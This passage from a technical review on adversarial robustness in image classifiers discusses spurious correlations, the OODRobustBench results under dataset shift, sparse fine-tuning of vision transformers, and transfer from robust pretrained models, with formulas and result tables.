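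The tint raised one colour channel by 0.25, or about 64 brightness steps. Common $\ell_\infty$ attacks change each value by at most 8 steps, too little to remove the tint. Relying on the tint helps only if it is correlated with the label in the same way at test time, as it was in these test images. A network could therefore score well under attack by using the tint, but fail on images from other sources where that correlation doesn't hold.

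### When $\ell_\infty$ attacks might reduce the reliance

In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) looked for conditions under which adversarial training could make a model rely less on a spurious feature. They used a Gaussian model that *On the Effect of Key Factors in Spurious Correlation* (Wang and Wang, 2024) had developed for ordinary training.

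The label $y$ is +1 or −1, say waterbird or landbird. The core feature always agrees with the label, while the spurious feature agrees with it in a share $\zeta$ of the training images, the majority group. Each feature forms two Gaussian clouds, centred on $+\mu_n$ and $-\mu_n$, with covariance $\Sigma_n$. The separability of a feature is

$$m_n=\mu_n^{T}\Sigma_n^{-1}\mu_n,$$

which is larger when the clouds are further apart relative to their spread. A linear classifier that used only this feature would identify the correct cloud with probability $\Phi(\sqrt{m_n})$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function.

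Let $\tau$ be the classifier's relative weight on the spurious feature. It is 0 if the classifier ignores the feature, and 1 if it trusts the feature as fully as the core one. Accuracy on each group is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{m_1\pm\tau m_2}{\sqrt{m_1+\tau^2m_2}}\right),$$

with a plus sign for the majority group and a minus sign for the minority, where the spurious feature points to the wrong label.

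Suppose the bird is fairly hard to recognise ($m_1=1$) and the background easy ($m_2=4$). With $\tau=0.5$, the fraction is $3/\sqrt2=2.12$ for the majority and $-1/\sqrt2=-0.71$ for the minority, which gives accuracies of 98% and 24%. With $\tau=0.1$, the accuracies are 92% and 72%. The last column of the table gives the value of $\zeta$ at which ordinary training would choose that weight.

| Weight $\tau$ | Majority group | Minority group | Balanced average | Majority share $\zeta$ in training |
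|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 84% | 84% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 92% | 72% | 82% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 98% | 24% | 61% | 96% |

These values of $\zeta$ come from the condition for the most accurate linear classifier on the training data,

$$\tau=\tanh\!\left(\tfrac12\ln\frac{\zeta}{1-\zeta}-\frac{m_1\tau m_2}{m_1+\tau^2m_2}\right).$$

The example involves no attack, but it shows how much a change in $\tau$ matters. When 96% of training images are in the majority group, using the background raises average training accuracy from 84% to 95% but lowers accuracy on balanced data by 23 points.

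Separability matters as much as the correlation. In Wang and Wang's simulations with $\zeta=0.999$, balanced accuracy was 52.8% with $m_1=2$ and $m_2=5$, 82.7% with both at 5, and 97.0% with $m_1=5$ and $m_2=2$. Their model also describes ordinary training on real images well. They used a network's accuracy at two high values of $\zeta$ to closely predict its accuracy at other values, including for deep networks on a version of Waterbirds.

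Adversarial training is harder to analyse because the attack changes whenever the classifier does. Wang and colleagues replace it with two stages of training, the first on clean data and the second on perturbed data. The whole procedure has four steps:

1. Train a classifier on clean data.
2. Perturb every training example against this fixed classifier, in a single step. An $\ell_\infty$ attack changes every feature value by $\varepsilon$, while an $\ell_2$ attack changes each one in proportion to its weight.
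3. Train a new classifier on the perturbed data.
4. Compare the two classifiers on clean, balanced data.

They derived equations for the new classifier's weights and accuracy, then solved them for many combinations of $m_1$, $m_2$ and $\zeta$. When the spurious feature was more separable and the correlation severe, both kinds of attack could lower balanced accuracy. But $\ell_\infty$ attacks could raise it when the correlation was moderate, across a broad range of separabilities, or when the correlation was severe but the core feature was more separable.

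A simplified calculation helps explain this. Suppose each feature is a single number with a variance of 1 within each cloud, and we fit the classifier by least squares. The background points the wrong way in some images, so its average signal is $(2\zeta-1)\sqrt{m_2}$, compared with $\sqrt{m_1}$ for the bird. An $\ell_\infty$ attack subtracts $\varepsilon$ from both, which removes a larger proportion of the weaker signal. With $m_1=1$ and $m_2=4$, the bird's signal is 1. When $\zeta=0.7$, the background's signal is 0.8, so the attack shifts weight towards the bird. When $\zeta=0.95$, the background's signal is 1.8, so the attack shifts weight towards the background.

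An $\ell_2$ attack works differently. Because the background is inconsistent, the classifier gives it less weight relative to its average signal than it gives the bird. The attack therefore removes a smaller proportion of the background's signal than of the bird's, and the classifier comes to rely more on the background.

Wang and colleagues checked their results only on two-dimensional synthetic data with a linear classifier. The two-stage shortcut and standard adversarial training gave similar patterns, which supports using the shortcut in this simple setting. The gains may be small, since the theoretical maps use a perturbation budget of 0.01 with cloud centres between 0.5 and 3 from zero.

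These maps also give every feature the same spread, so a more separable feature always has a larger scale. They therefore can't show whether separability matters apart from the scale that Moayeri and colleagues emphasised. The conditions might explain why $\ell_\infty$ training reduced reliance on backgrounds in some of the pretrained networks, but testing this would require estimating how separable those networks' features are, which Wang and colleagues describe as difficult for real images.

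## Does resistance to attacks hold when the data change?

Only part of a network's resistance to attacks carries over to changed data. Networks that best withstand attacks on images like their training data usually also best withstand attacks on corrupted or newly collected images, but nearly all lose a large share of their robust accuracy when the data change. The earlier tests measured accuracy on shifted images without an attacker, whereas in these tests an attacker alters the shifted images. The classes stay the same.

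Robust accuracy under shift is the share of images from a second source $\mathcal{D}'$ that a network labels correctly whatever the attacker does within the budget:

$$R_{\mathcal{D}'}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}'}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)=y\}\Big].$$

The attacker's changes are measured from the shifted image. If a photograph of a banana is already foggy, the attacker may change the foggy version by up to $\varepsilon$, and the fog doesn't count toward that limit.

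This score is the network's clean accuracy on the shifted images multiplied by the share of those correct predictions that remain correct under attack. A shift can lower either factor.

### The OODRobustBench comparison

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran the largest study of this question, *OODRobustBench*, with about 60,700 adversarial evaluations on 706 networks, nearly all adversarially trained. They took 187 networks from published work and trained the rest. The networks include 396 trained on CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, 239 trained on CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, and 56 trained on ImageNet with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255.

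The benchmark has 23 dataset shifts: the 15 standard corruptions, four natural shifts for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet. The ImageNet shifts are ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. The CIFAR-10 shifts are two repeats of the original collection, ImageNet images from similar classes (CINIC-10), and shrunken drawings and other renditions (CIFAR10-R). Each corruption has five severities, so each network is tested on 79 shifted test sets. In the overall score, the four natural sets together count as much as the 75 corrupted ones.

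AutoAttack would have been too slow for so many tests, so Li and colleagues used MM5, an attack about 32 times faster. When they tested ten networks on shifted images with both attacks, the results agreed to within 0.4 points.

Robust accuracy fell by an average of 18 points for the $\ell_\infty$ networks on CIFAR-10, 20 for the $\ell_2$ networks and 27 for those on ImageNet. The $\ell_\infty$ networks on CIFAR-10 lost the most on renditions (38 points), low contrast (32) and fog (30). Fog and low contrast are also the corruptions on which adversarial training tends to lower accuracy when there is no attack.

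The next table gives percentages for seven of these CIFAR-10 networks. The last column is average accuracy on ordinary images under six attacks that differ from the one used in training.

| Training method | Clean, ordinary images | Clean, shifted images | Robust, ordinary images | Robust, shifted images | Unfamiliar attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDM (adds images from a diffusion model) | 93.2 | 76.0 | 70.7 | 44.4 | 35.8 |
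| PORT | 87.2 | 69.2 | 62.7 | 40.7 | 32.3 |
| HAT | 88.1 | 69.4 | 60.9 | 35.1 | 30.2 |
| AWP | 88.2 | 69.8 | 60.1 | 38.2 | 31.3 |
| HE | 85.1 | 66.9 | 53.8 | 32.4 | 46.2 |
| TRADES | 84.9 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 31.6 | 26.5 |
| FBF (uses single-step attacks) | 83.3 | 64.9 | 43.3 | 25.3 | 24.8 |

Ordinary mistakes on shifted images explain only part of the drop in accuracy under attack. The BDM network labels 93.2% of ordinary images correctly, and about 76% of those labels stay correct under attack. On shifted images, it labels 76.0% correctly, and only about 58% of those labels stay correct.

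Li and colleagues stress that the most robust networks lose the most. Under dataset shift, the BDM network loses 26.3 points of robust accuracy and the FBF network loses 18.0. But BDM starts with higher robust accuracy and keeps a larger share of it (63%, compared with 58% for FBF), so it is still the better choice on shifted data. Its larger loss in points means that progress on the ordinary test only partly carries over. Between these two networks, each extra point of robust accuracy on ordinary images comes with about 0.7 points on shifted ones.

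Corruption training without attacks gives no protection against attacks on shifted images. Li and colleagues tested the model that topped a public ranking for corruption robustness. It labelled 83.5% of shifted images correctly without an attack and 0.5% under attack.

### A strong correlation with a large loss

For most shifts, robust accuracy on ordinary images closely predicts robust accuracy on shifted ones, with an $R^2$ above 0.9. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy had no evident relation to robust accuracy under shift, partly because many of the networks that Li and colleagues trained were accurate but not very robust.

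Wenzel and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuned networks. They correlated each measure, including error under attack (adversarial error), on in-distribution (ID) data with the same measure on out-of-distribution (OOD) data. Adversarial error had the strongest correlation and calibration the weakest. They concluded that models respond similarly to attacks on both kinds of data.

That conclusion is compatible with losses of 20 points or more, because a rank correlation depends only on the order of the models. If every network lost exactly 20 points, the correlation would be perfect. The seven networks in the table lose 22 points on average, yet the rank correlation between their robust accuracies on ordinary and shifted images is 0.96, because only HAT and AWP change places. A high correlation therefore helps someone choose between networks, but it doesn't show whether the chosen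 one will be robust enough. Judging that also requires the fitted line or a direct test on shifted data.

The two studies also cover very different networks. Wenzel and colleagues attacked undefended networks with small perturbations, so they mostly compared how fragile such networks are. Li and colleagues used an $\ell_2$ budget at least 25 times as large, on networks trained to withstand it. Their results are the better guide to whether deliberate defences still work when the data shift.

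Even in Li and colleagues' data, the fit was relatively poor for renditions, ImageNet-A, noise, fog and contrast. On CIFAR-10, it got worse for several of these shifts when they removed the weaker networks. Much of the correlation under those shifts thus comes from differences between good and poor networks, so the prediction is less useful for choosing among the best networks, where it would help most.

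Li and colleagues measured how often pairs of robust networks gave the same answer on attacked images. Agreement on ordinary images closely predicted agreement on shifted ones, with an $R^2$ of 0.99 for CIFAR-10.1, a re-collected version of the CIFAR-10 test set, and 0.95 for impulse noise. Measuring agreement doesn't require correct answers, so a user could estimate the loss of robustness from unlabelled images.

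### A collapse under noise

Forecasts of robustness under shift can fail badly for a single network. One HAT network, trained with a method meant to reduce the loss of clean accuracy, lost 46 points of robust accuracy under Gaussian noise, when the average loss was 9. It also lost 43 points under impulse noise and 38 under shot noise, against averages of 12 and 8. An ordinary test of accuracy under shift would have done little to reveal these losses, because the network averaged 69.4% over all the shifts, almost the same as AWP's 69.8%.

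HAT itself probably didn't cause the collapse. Three other public networks trained with HAT had no such collapse, including a smaller one that also used synthetic training images. Similar collapses occurred consistently in networks adversarially trained with AutoAugment or another augmentation method, IDBH. Li and colleagues suspect the cause is an image transformation that only those two methods share, but they didn't isolate its effect. AutoAugment had improved ordinary networks' accuracy in noise, but a technique that helps there can still do harm under attack.

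### How far the trend can be extended

Li and colleagues extended each fitted line to a hypothetical network with 100% robust accuracy on ordinary images:

$$\text{predicted limit}=\text{slope}\times100+\text{intercept}.$$

For dataset shift, this gave 66% for the $\ell_\infty$ networks on CIFAR-10, 71% for the $\ell_2$ networks and 43% for ImageNet. For ImageNet images in fog, the slope was about 0.1, so ten more points on ordinary images would add about one point in fog. They concluded that further improving existing methods is unlikely to make networks highly robust under shift.

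The calculation assumes that future networks will follow the same line as current ones, and that the line stays straight far beyond the data. The best networks in the study reached about 71% on CIFAR-10 with $\ell_\infty$ attacks and 60% on ImageNet. The calculation also depends on the scale. Li and colleagues fitted raw percentages, while Taori and colleagues had used log-odds for clean accuracy. On a log-odds scale, any rising line reaches 100% on shifted data when ordinary robust accuracy reaches 100%, so the calculation would not give a limit below 100%.

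The next table shows how much this matters. Each column of predictions comes from a line drawn through the BDM and FBF networks above, using a different scale for each column.

| Robust accuracy on ordinary images | Prediction from raw percentages | Prediction from log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 37% | 36% |
| 80% | 51% | 54% |
| 90% | 58% | 68% |
| 99% | 64% | 93% |

The two lines nearly coincide over the range of existing networks but are almost 30 points apart at the end, so the predicted limits are weak evidence about what is possible in principle. They are more informative about the near future, where robust accuracy under shift is far below robust accuracy without shift on both lines.

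On ImageNet, much of the low limit on robust accuracy comes from mistakes that networks make without any attack. The most robust network correctly labelled only 45.8% of shifted images when they were not attacked, so its robust accuracy on them can't exceed that.

Li and colleagues looked for methods that beat the trend by calculating effective robustness with robust accuracy instead of clean accuracy. More training data, other architectures and most data augmentation made little difference under dataset shift. Excluding one network that had hardly any robustness to begin with, the largest gain in their comparisons of techniques was 1.7 points, from variation regularisation. This method was designed to defend against unfamiliar attacks, and the networks trained with it were much less accurate on clean images.

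### Attacks on adapted vision transformers

Most of the CIFAR-10 networks above learned their task from scratch. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* provides newer evidence on pretrained models. It starts from a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet and adapts it to a smaller dataset by adversarial training with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. Its method, SAFT, works in three steps:

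1. Run adversarial training for one pass through the data, and add up the size of the gradient for each weight.
2. Select the 5% of weights with the largest totals, searching only the transformer's main weight matrices.
3. Return to the pretrained model and train it adversarially, changing only the selected weights.

The choice of weights matters. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 11.9% with a random 5% of the weights, compared with 44.4% with the weights SAFT selected.

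The next table compares SAFT with training all the weights and with LoRA. Each cell gives accuracy without an attack, then accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. The corrupted sets use the highest corruption severity.

| Test data | All weights | LoRA | SAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.0 / 43.6 | 79.5 / 41.6 | 82.6 / 44.4 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 72.8 / 25.1 | 66.5 / 27.1 | 70.0 / 28.2 |
| CINIC-10, images from ImageNet | 60.6 / 22.5 | 56.8 / 23.3 | 59.1 / 24.3 |
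| CIFAR-10-C | 69.6 / 25.2 | 65.5 / 26.8 | 68.3 / 27.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 64.1 / 24.4 | 60.8 / 22.3 | 62.6 / 24.8 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 43.8 / 11.4 | 41.8 / 11.4 | 43.8 / 12.5 |

Even with pretraining, every method lost at least 14 points of robust accuracy on each shifted version of CIFAR-10. Training all the weights beat LoRA by 2 points under attack on CIFAR-10 but trailed it on all three shifted versions. It had the highest clean accuracy on each of them, so it trailed because a smaller share of the images it labelled correctly withstood the attack. On CIFAR-10.1, that share was 34%, compared with 41% for LoRA and 40% for SAFT.

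The paper suggests that changing few weights limits robust overfitting, in which a network learns to resist attacks on its training images but not on new ones. That could also explain the results under shift, but the experiments don't test this directly. Some of the differences are also small, and CIFAR-10.1 has about 2,000 images, so each robust accuracy has a standard error of about one point. The tests on shifted data used only PGD, and on ordinary CIFAR-10 images AutoAttack gave scores 2.4 to 3.0 points lower than PGD did.

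Adversarial training lowered accuracy when there was no attack. A version of the transformer trained without it scored 77.0% on CIFAR-10-C, higher than all three adapted models, but 0% under attack.

### Unfamiliar kinds of attack

The attack, as well as the data, can differ from those used in training. Li and colleagues tested this on ordinary images with six attacks that most of the networks hadn't trained against. Two used a larger budget or a different norm. Of the other four, ReColor changes colours, StAdv shifts pixels slightly, and PPGD and LPA limit the change in a measure of perceived similarity rather than in pixel values.

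Average robust accuracy was lower than accuracy under the familiar attack by 18 points for the $\ell_\infty$ networks on CIFAR-10, 42 points for the $\ell_2$ networks and 22 points for ImageNet. Robustness to the familiar attack predicted robustness to other norms and budgets fairly well, with an $R^2$ above 0.7, and it also predicted robustness to ReColor well. For LPA and StAdv, the $R^2$ was close to zero among the $\ell_\infty$ networks on CIFAR-10. A single robust accuracy is therefore a poor guide to robustness against attacks that people wouldn't describe in terms of pixel distance. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) uses 21 types of attack and notes that evaluations are still often limited to one.

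Three training methods far exceeded the trend, HE by 16 points, MMA by 11 and AS by 9. These gains need checking with other attacks. MM5 had already slightly overestimated the MMA network's robustness on ordinary images, so Li and colleagues used a stronger version of MM5 on that network. Training against several kinds of attack also raises the scores, but partly because the test attacks are then familiar.

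Attacks and corruptions can also combine. Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, pasted adversarial patches, small visible patterns like stickers, onto ImageNet photographs and then added moderate noise. Other researchers had designed the patches to fool three older networks. A ResNet-50 scored 82.7% on clean images, 60.9% with patches and 12.5% with patches and impulse noise. A vision transformer scored 85.1%, 82.7% and 62.8%. The results don't include accuracy with noise alone, so some of the drop may come from the noise alone. But the patches' success rate against the ResNet-50 also rose, from 7% to 30%, which suggests that noise made them more effective.

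Test-time adaptation updates a network on incoming images to help it cope with a shift, but this also gives an attacker a chance to influence the update. In *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026), such attacks generally succeeded more often under stronger corruptions, such as glass blur and Gaussian noise, and were among the least successful under brightness changes.

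Some defences leave the network unchanged and correct its features for each image. *ReACT-CLIP* (Malik, Aremu and colleagues, 2026) reports about 60% robust accuracy over 12 datasets for attack budgets from 1/255 to 16/255, and also gains on shifted versions of ImageNet. However, the attacks were computed against the original CLIP model, without accounting for the defence. An attacker who knew about the correction could aim for changes that survive it. Li and colleagues excluded defences that rely on randomness, as this one does, because they can look strong until someone designs an attack for them.

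## Do adversarially robust pretrained models do better on new tasks?

Adversarially robust image models are often more accurate on a new task than ordinary ones, even though they are less accurate on ImageNet. The advantage can be large when the user trains only a new final layer, but it is usually small after full fine-tuning. Their robustness is less certain to carry over, and depends on how the user adapts the model and how much the new images resemble the pretraining images.

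Most of the tests so far changed the images but kept the same classes. In this section, the user also has new classes and training images for them. Transfer performance is clean accuracy on the new task after adaptation, and robustness transfer is how much of the model's robustness remains.

### Clean accuracy after adaptation

In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) trained four sizes of ResNet on ImageNet, with and without $\ell_2$ attacks, and adapted them to 12 image datasets. For each dataset they picked the best architecture, training settings and attack budget, then measured accuracy in ten fresh runs. The table gives the results in per cent.

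| New task | Linear probing, ordinary | Linear probing, robust | Full fine-tuning, ordinary | Full fine-tuning, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 60.1 | 81.2 | 86.2 | 89.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.3 | 95.5 | 97.7 | 98.7 |
| Cars | 44.5 | 51.4 | 91.4 | 91.4 |
| Aircraft | 38.5 | 44.2 | 86.2 | 86.3 |
| Food | 65.7 | 69.3 | 88.6 | 89.1 |
| Scenes (SUN397) | 56.0 | 58.8 | 63.9 | 65.0 |
| Caltech-101 | 90.0 | 92.5 | 94.9 | 95.7 |
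| Caltech-256 | 82.9 | 85.2 | 86.5 | 87.9 |
| Birds | 48.4 | 50.8 | 75.9 | 76.4 |
| Flowers | 91.8 | 92.1 | 97.1 | 96.9 |
| Pets | 91.9 | 92.1 | 94.4 | 94.4 |
| Textures | 70.3 | 70.4 | 76.1 | 77.1 |

With linear probing, the robust networks scored 5.2 points higher than ordinary ones on average, but the gain drops to 2.7 points across the ten datasets left when the two CIFAR datasets are excluded. After full fine-tuning, the average gain was only 0.8 points, and the ordinary networks did very slightly better on flowers and pets. Robust backbones also did better than an ordinary one in object detection and in segmentation, where a model outlines each object.

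Adversarially robust networks can do better on new tasks than standard ones despite their lower ImageNet accuracy, which usually predicts worse transfer. Salman and colleagues argue that accuracy and robustness each help separately. One architecture scored 73.7% on ImageNet and 96.1% on CIFAR-10 after ordinary pretraining. After adversarial pretraining with a budget of 3, it scored only 56.8% on ImageNet but 97.3% on CIFAR-10. Among networks trained with this budget, those with higher ImageNet accuracy also did better on CIFAR-10 ($R^2=0.97$).

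### The choice of budget

The best budget was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100. For the other datasets, it tended to be about ten times smaller. A user therefore has to try several networks rather than just download the most robust one available.

Salman and colleagues think the best budget depends on how fine the differences between classes are. A network trained with budget $\varepsilon$ learns to ignore changes smaller than $\varepsilon$. If two classes differed only in the brightness of one pixel, and by less than $\varepsilon$, the network couldn't tell them apart.

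Salman and colleagues enlarged CIFAR images from 32 pixels wide to ImageNet's 224. Each original pixel then covers about 49 new ones, so a difference in one original pixel has roughly seven times the $\ell_2$ length, which leaves more room for a large budget. To test this idea, they shrank the images in all 12 datasets to 32 by 32 pixels and enlarged them again. Accuracy on every dataset then varied with the budget almost as it did on CIFAR. The result fits their explanation, though shrinking also removes fine detail, which ordinary networks use more than robust ones do.

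### Better features or stronger regularisation?

One explanation for the gains is that adversarial training produces better features. It makes a network ignore small changes that people also ignore, so its features may resemble the ones people use. As support, Salman and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers could approximately reconstruct an image from a robust network's features but not from an ordinary network's. They still describe the cause as an open problem.

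Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Models may not Transfer Better*, credit regularisation instead, meaning any restriction on the functions that a network can learn. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of feature extractors that a training method can produce, $S$ the original task and $T$ the new one. They prove that

$$\text{loss on }T\;\le\;\text{loss on }S+d_{\mathcal{F}}(S,T),$$

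where the user has trained the best possible final layer for $T$. The last term is the largest gap, over all extractors in $\mathcal{F}$, between the best achievable losses on the two tasks. Removing extractors from $\mathcal{F}$ can only shrink this gap or leave it unchanged. Under certain conditions adversarial training does restrict $\mathcal{F}$, but so do other methods that give no protection against attacks.

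They also describe a case where robustness does not affect transfer. Suppose all real images lie on a thin surface within the space of possible images. Clean accuracy on either task then depends only on how the network behaves on that surface, but an attacker can push images off it. A network that behaves badly off the surface could therefore be vulnerable to attack and still transfer well.

Xu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks and then retrained only the final layer to transfer them from CIFAR-10 to photographs of house numbers and from ImageNet to CIFAR-10. When they forced the original final layer to have larger weights, which lets the feature extractor have smaller ones, their transfer score rose and robust accuracy fell, with a correlation of about −0.9. Training on blurred or shrunken ImageNet images also raised the transfer score for CIFAR-10 and lowered robustness.

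The transfer score needs care, because it is relative:

$$(\mathrm{acc}_T-\mathrm{acc}_S)-(\mathrm{acc}^{v}_T-\mathrm{acc}^{v}_S),$$

where $v$ marks an ordinary network. Suppose regularisation lowers accuracy from 95% to 85% on the original task and from 50% to 45% on the new one. The score is +5, although the network has become worse at both. The theorem has the same limitation, since a smaller $\mathcal{F}$ can raise the loss on $S$. Xu and colleagues do report that simple regularisation sometimes gave higher absolute accuracy than either ordinary or adversarial training. Their work shows that a network can transfer well without being robust, but it doesn't fully account for the absolute gains in the table above.

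The blur experiment may explain part of the large CIFAR gains. Enlarged CIFAR images have little fine detail, and adversarial training makes networks depend more on low frequencies. Training on blurred images could have a similar effect without any attacks.

### Do robust networks classify as people do?

If robustness made features more human, we might expect more robust networks to agree more with people about what an image shows. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested this with images designed to make robust classifiers disagree:

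1. Choose two of four highly robust ImageNet classifiers, and give each a different target class, such as lion and race car.
2. Use an image generator to make candidate pictures, and measure the probability that each classifier gives to its target.
3. Adjust the generator's inputs by evolutionary search until both probabilities are high.
4. Ask people which of the two classes the picture shows.

They produced 1,008 images this way and collected ten judgements of each from a group of 60 participants. Each classifier agreed with people on 48.6–51.3% of the images designed to fool it, about the same as guessing. A person's answer matched the majority view of the other participants 85.0–86.8% of the time, so the images were not simply ambiguous.

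These images targeted the classifiers' weaknesses, so a fairer comparison uses 17 other robust models that weren't used to make the images. These models agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The models' accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack did not correlate significantly with their agreement with participants. Among the original four classifiers, the least robust agreed with people more often than the most robust did on images made for other pairs of classifiers.

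This is evidence against the idea that networks keep getting closer to human vision as they become more robust. It is weaker evidence against the feature explanation as a whole. With 17 models, a correlation would have to be about 0.5 to be significant even without correcting for multiple tests, so the study could have missed a moderate one. All the models were robust, so the study did not compare robust networks with ordinary ones. Reznik and colleagues cite earlier work on small images in which people usually agreed with a robust network over an ordinary one. The models were also trained with $\ell_\infty$ attacks at 4/255, whereas Salman and colleagues used $\ell_2$ attacks. Finally, features can be useful for a new task without being human-like.

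### Transfer and robustness to shifts

Models that are more robust to natural shifts and corruptions also tend to transfer better, but mostly because both robustness and transfer are correlated with ImageNet accuracy. In *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Djolonga, Yung and colleagues compared 39 models on 23 robustness measures and 19 new tasks, with 1,000 labelled examples for each task. Average robustness had a correlation of 0.73 with average transfer performance, no stronger than the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and transfer. When they subtracted each model's ImageNet accuracy from its robustness score, the correlation with transfer fell to 0.12.

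No robustness measure predicted transfer well for the tasks least like ImageNet, such as those involving medical images, satellite images or the layout of synthetic scenes. ImageNet accuracy was the best predictor for the synthetic-scene tasks. Some models also transferred worse than expected from their robustness, and Djolonga and colleagues mention the way a network normalises its internal values as one possible reason.

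The study measured robustness to corruptions, new photographs and video, but not to deliberate attacks, so it doesn't contradict Salman and colleagues. It does suggest that a backbone's corruption and shift scores add little to its ImageNet accuracy as a guide to choosing one for a new task. More pretraining data and larger networks improved both transfer and robustness. Pretraining a large ResNet on 13 million images instead of 1 million, with ten times as many training steps, cut errors on most of the shifted test sets by 20–30%.

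### Corruption robustness after adaptation

Even if a robust backbone raises clean accuracy, the model built on it may not be robust. In *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Yamada and Otani (2022) tested this with the 15 standard corruptions. They used an ordinary ResNet-50, two ResNet-50s trained to resist corruptions, and Swin-T, a small vision transformer with no such training. One of the robust ResNets was trained with ANT, which uses difficult noise, and the other with DeepAugment and AugMix.

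They first froze each backbone and trained new parts for object detection on COCO and segmentation on ADE20K. The table shows the percentage of clean performance lost on corrupted images, for detection and then segmentation.

| Backbone | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 36.1 / 49.0 | 44.0 / 29.4 | 17.6 / 25.7 | 21.2 / 17.0 |
| ResNet-50, ANT | 21.9 / 17.8 | 39.3 / 23.4 | 16.2 / 25.6 | 17.7 / 13.0 |
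| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 16.4 / 20.1 | 29.3 / 19.5 | 11.3 / 19.1 | 15.5 / 13.0 |
| Swin-T, ordinary | 18.0 / 13.6 | 38.2 / 23.5 | 10.1 / 14.3 | 17.9 / 16.4 |

Much of the robustness carried over. ANT's benefit was largest on noise, which it had trained on, and almost absent on weather in segmentation.

Full fine-tuning can overwrite the robust features. The two robust ResNets still lost less performance than the ordinary one in detection and segmentation, but Swin-T lost the least. On CIFAR-10, however, the ordinary ResNet-50 lost the smallest share of its accuracy. Yamada and Otani suggest that robustness from an architecture survives fine-tuning better than robustness stored in the weights. They compared only two architectures, so the idea needs testing on more.

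A lower learning rate, which changes the weights less, preserved more robustness but reduced clean performance. Another option is to distort images again during fine-tuning. With an augmentation method called PRIME, the share of performance lost fell on both tasks:

| Task and measure | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with PRIME |
|---|---|---|
| Detection, clean | 36.4 | 31.5 |
| Detection, corrupted | 28.3 | 24.8 |
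| Detection, share lost | 22.3% | 21.2% |
| Segmentation, clean | 40.6 | 40.9 |
| Segmentation, corrupted | 28.6 | 30.6 |
| Segmentation, share lost | 29.7% | 25.3% |

The segmentation model improved, but the detector became worse on both clean and corrupted images. The detector lost a smaller share of its performance to corruption, but this reflects its lower starting point on clean images. The same caution applies to the CIFAR-10 result above, because it is also a share.

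Yamada and Otani also fine-tuned four of Salman and colleagues' adversarially trained networks, with budgets from 0.1 to 5, and concluded that adversarial pretraining doesn't help corruption robustness to transfer. Their results are more mixed. The network with the smallest budget was the most robust of the four on ImageNet-C but lost the largest share of its performance after adaptation. Networks with larger budgets lost smaller shares, though they were also worse on clean images. The ranking on ImageNet-C predicted these losses poorly, but this doesn't show that adversarial pretraining had no benefit.

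### Why frozen features limit resistance to attack

For attacks, there is a mathematical link between the robustness of a frozen backbone and that of the classifier built on it. Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, measure how far an attacker can move the features $g(x)$ of an image. Averaged over $n$ images, this is the adversarial sensitivity:

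$$A=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\|g(x_i+\delta)-g(x_i)\|_2.$$

Computing it requires no labels, so a user can do so before training anything. The bound follows in three steps:

1. The final layer gives class $k$ the score $w_k\cdot g(x)$. An attack that moves the features by a distance $s$ can change this score by at most $\|w_k\|_2\,s$.
2. The usual classification loss, cross-entropy, changes by at most twice the largest change in any class score.
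3. Averaging over the images gives

$$\text{loss under attack}-\text{clean loss}\;\le\;2\,\max_k\|w_k\|_2\;A.$$

So if the features barely move, and the final layer's weights are not too large, an attack can't do much harm. A related result concerns single images. If the classifier chooses class $y$, no attack can change its answer as long as the features move by less than

$$\min_{j\ne y}\frac{(w_y-w_j)\cdot g(x)}{\|w_y-w_j\|_2},$$

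which is the distance from the image's features to the nearest boundary between $y$ and another class.

Nern and colleagues tested the theory on two adversarially trained networks, one pretrained on CIFAR-100 and one on ImageNet. They adapted both networks on clean images, then attacked them with 20 steps of PGD. The attack budget was 8/255 for the first network but only 1/255 for the second, so the two halves of the table are not directly comparable. Each accuracy cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, in per cent.

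| Pretraining | New task | Sensitivity before adaptation | Linear probing | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 70.9 / 42.2 | 94.2 / 3.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 2.11 | 84.0 / 56.2 | 95.1 / 40.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image (scenes) | 1.05 | 78.5 / 56.8 | 90.1 / 7.5 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 92.4 / 15.8 | 98.6 / 38.4 |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 87.2 / 0 | 95.7 / 63.5 |
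| ImageNet | Intel Image | 2.75 | 91.2 / 85.3 | 93.9 / 85.8 |

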